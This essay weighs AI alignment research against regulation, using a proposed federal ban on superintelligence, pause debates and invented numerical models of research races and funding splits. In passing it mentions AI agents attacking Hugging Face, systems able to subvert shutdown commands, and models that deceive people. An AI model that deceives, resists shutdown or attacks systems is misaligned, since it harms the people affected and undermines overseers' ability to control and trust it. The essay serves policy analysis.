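Developers could align their AI systems with society's interests, and such a system would reject a process that polluted too much even if no law prohibited it. But people disagree about how much pollution is acceptable, and legislatures exist partly to settle such disagreements. The system would still need laws to know how much pollution society had decided to accept.

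### If a ban were enforced

Regulation most clearly replaces alignment when it bans building the system. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently forbid any AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

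The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. These systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has said the United States will "only encourage superintelligence", so he would probably veto the bill.

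A ban that kept anyone from building superintelligence would remove the need to align it, but developers would still have to align every system they were allowed to build. Those systems could still be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably fell short of the bill's definition of superintelligence. Under the bill, the new department would have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and judge whether other advanced systems were safe enough to approve. It would need alignment research for both tasks.

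How much alignment the ban replaces depends on which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than their announcement does. It includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban using this definition would make alignment unnecessary for more systems, but it would also stop a larger number of useful ones.

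### How long the ban lasts

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why a ban could become harder to maintain. While the ban lasts, researchers keep discovering software techniques that nobody is allowed to use, and more companies and countries acquire enough computing power to use them. Anyone who then broke the ban could advance very quickly, perhaps to superintelligence within a week. Each country would be tempted to break the ban first, for fear that another might.

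Alignment research therefore remains useful under a ban, and a simple model shows how useful. Let *s* be the yearly rate at which researchers might solve alignment, and *c* the yearly rate at which someone might build superintelligence despite the ban. If both rates are constant and independent, researchers solve alignment first with probability *s*/(*s* + *c*). The table shows the effect of doubling *s* in an invented example.

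| Yearly rate at which superintelligence might arrive (*c*) | Researchers finish first if *s* = 10% | Researchers finish first if *s* = 20% | Gain from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no ban) | 17% | 29% | 12 points |
| 15% (weak ban) | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| 5% (strong ban) | 67% | 80% | 13 points |
| 1% (very strong ban) | 91% | 95% | 4 points |

A weak ban makes extra research more valuable, because researchers who would probably have run out of time now have a reasonable chance of finishing. A very strong ban makes extra research less valuable, because researchers would probably finish anyway. A stricter ban and a little extra research are complements while *c* is higher than *s*, and substitutes once *c* is lower. If Forethought is right, *c* would also rise as the ban continued, so governments should not assume that a strong ban will stay strong.

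### Using the time

*We're not ready* (2023) supports a US moratorium on larger training runs until there is a convincing, scientific way to limit the risks. On those terms, the moratorium could end only if safety research succeeded.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a longer delay. In this scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries make a verifiable deal, then spend a decade solving alignment, spreading AI's power widely and keeping the process reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the current path does not allow enough.

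The value of the time also depends on what researchers can study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative. But the same problem could return under a ban on superintelligence, because lessons from permitted models might not apply to it.

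### Amodei's case against a ban

Amodei wants to slow AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The usual reply to the first reason is that a pause need not be unilateral. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's plan, in which company leaders agree to pause if the others do, the United States and China then make a similar agreement, and the pause then becomes international. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make international agreements a goal of US policy, though its domestic ban would not depend on them.

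This answers the objection in principle, but the agreement may not be achievable for now. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and proposes an international standards body instead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make the danger from China manageable.

AI's potential benefits are a stronger argument against a broad pause than against a narrow ban on superintelligence. If developers could keep improving AI below that level, patients might still get many of the new treatments Amodei hopes for. Rodriguez and Cox say that economic growth would be extremely fast even in Plan A, though this is part of a scenario rather than evidence. The Sanders–Casar bill, however, would pause weaker systems too.

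Mowshowitz's main objection is to the third reason. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If Amodei would still refuse, competition from authoritarian states is not his decisive reason.

Others think Amodei's proposed speed limits are too permissive. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says they would let the industry get "dangerously close" to the self-improvement that Amodei wants to prevent, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot approve models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Under such a system, companies would carry on with government approval.

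That criticism also applies to part of the Sanders–Casar bill, because the new department would have to approve individual models once the pause ended. A permanent ban avoids this problem for systems that are clearly superintelligent, but officials would still have to decide which systems those are.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Even if alignment and regulation are complements, a foundation with $10 million left to spend must still decide where the money would add more safety.

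Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.2, and that $10 million would raise *a* by 0.02 or *r* by 0.01. In this invented example, alignment is twice as easy to improve as regulation. The table shows how much safety each choice would add.

| Pattern | Spend on alignment | Spend on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 |
| Law makes firms apply alignment | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 |

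Whether alignment or regulation is the better investment depends on how the two interact. If they are independent layers, alignment is better by a factor of four. If the law makes firms apply alignment methods, regulation is better, even though it is harder to improve, because weak regulation limits the use of methods that already exist.

A funder also needs to estimate what would happen without its money. Developers have commercial reasons to pay for some alignment research. If they would have funded four-fifths of the work anyway, the $10 million raises *a* by only 0.004. If the layers are independent, alignment then adds 0.0032, slightly less than regulation does. This supports the 2023 post's advice to leave alignment to industry, but only for work that industry would do. A better test for deception might need outside money if it makes every developer look worse.

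The political response could matter as much. If law makes firms apply alignment, the $10 million spent on alignment adds 0.004 to safety, but a fall in *r* of less than 0.01 would cancel that gain. A funder who thinks news of progress on alignment weakens support for law should therefore put more money into regulation, or into research that also helps regulators, such as better evaluations. There is still little direct evidence of how much such news weakens support.

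Dividing people between technical and regulatory work is harder than dividing money because people's choices affect their relationships with developers. *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), also from Astral Codex Ten, explains why few safety researchers campaigned against AI companies at the time. A campaign would have done the most harm to the companies that cared what those researchers thought, and could have given the lead to less careful ones. The post illustrates this with a choice between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044, with both dates explicitly made up. This objection is much weaker against a law that binds every developer.

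In a 2026 letter, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, asked employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) connects the letter with efforts to gain time for both regulation and AI that is safe by design. An alignment researcher deciding whether to leave would need to consider who would replace them, and whether they would do more good in their next work than with the access they gave up.

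Researchers can support regulation in some ways without giving up technical work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill while working on safety at OpenAI. Signing a statement takes very little time away from research, though it may carry personal risk.
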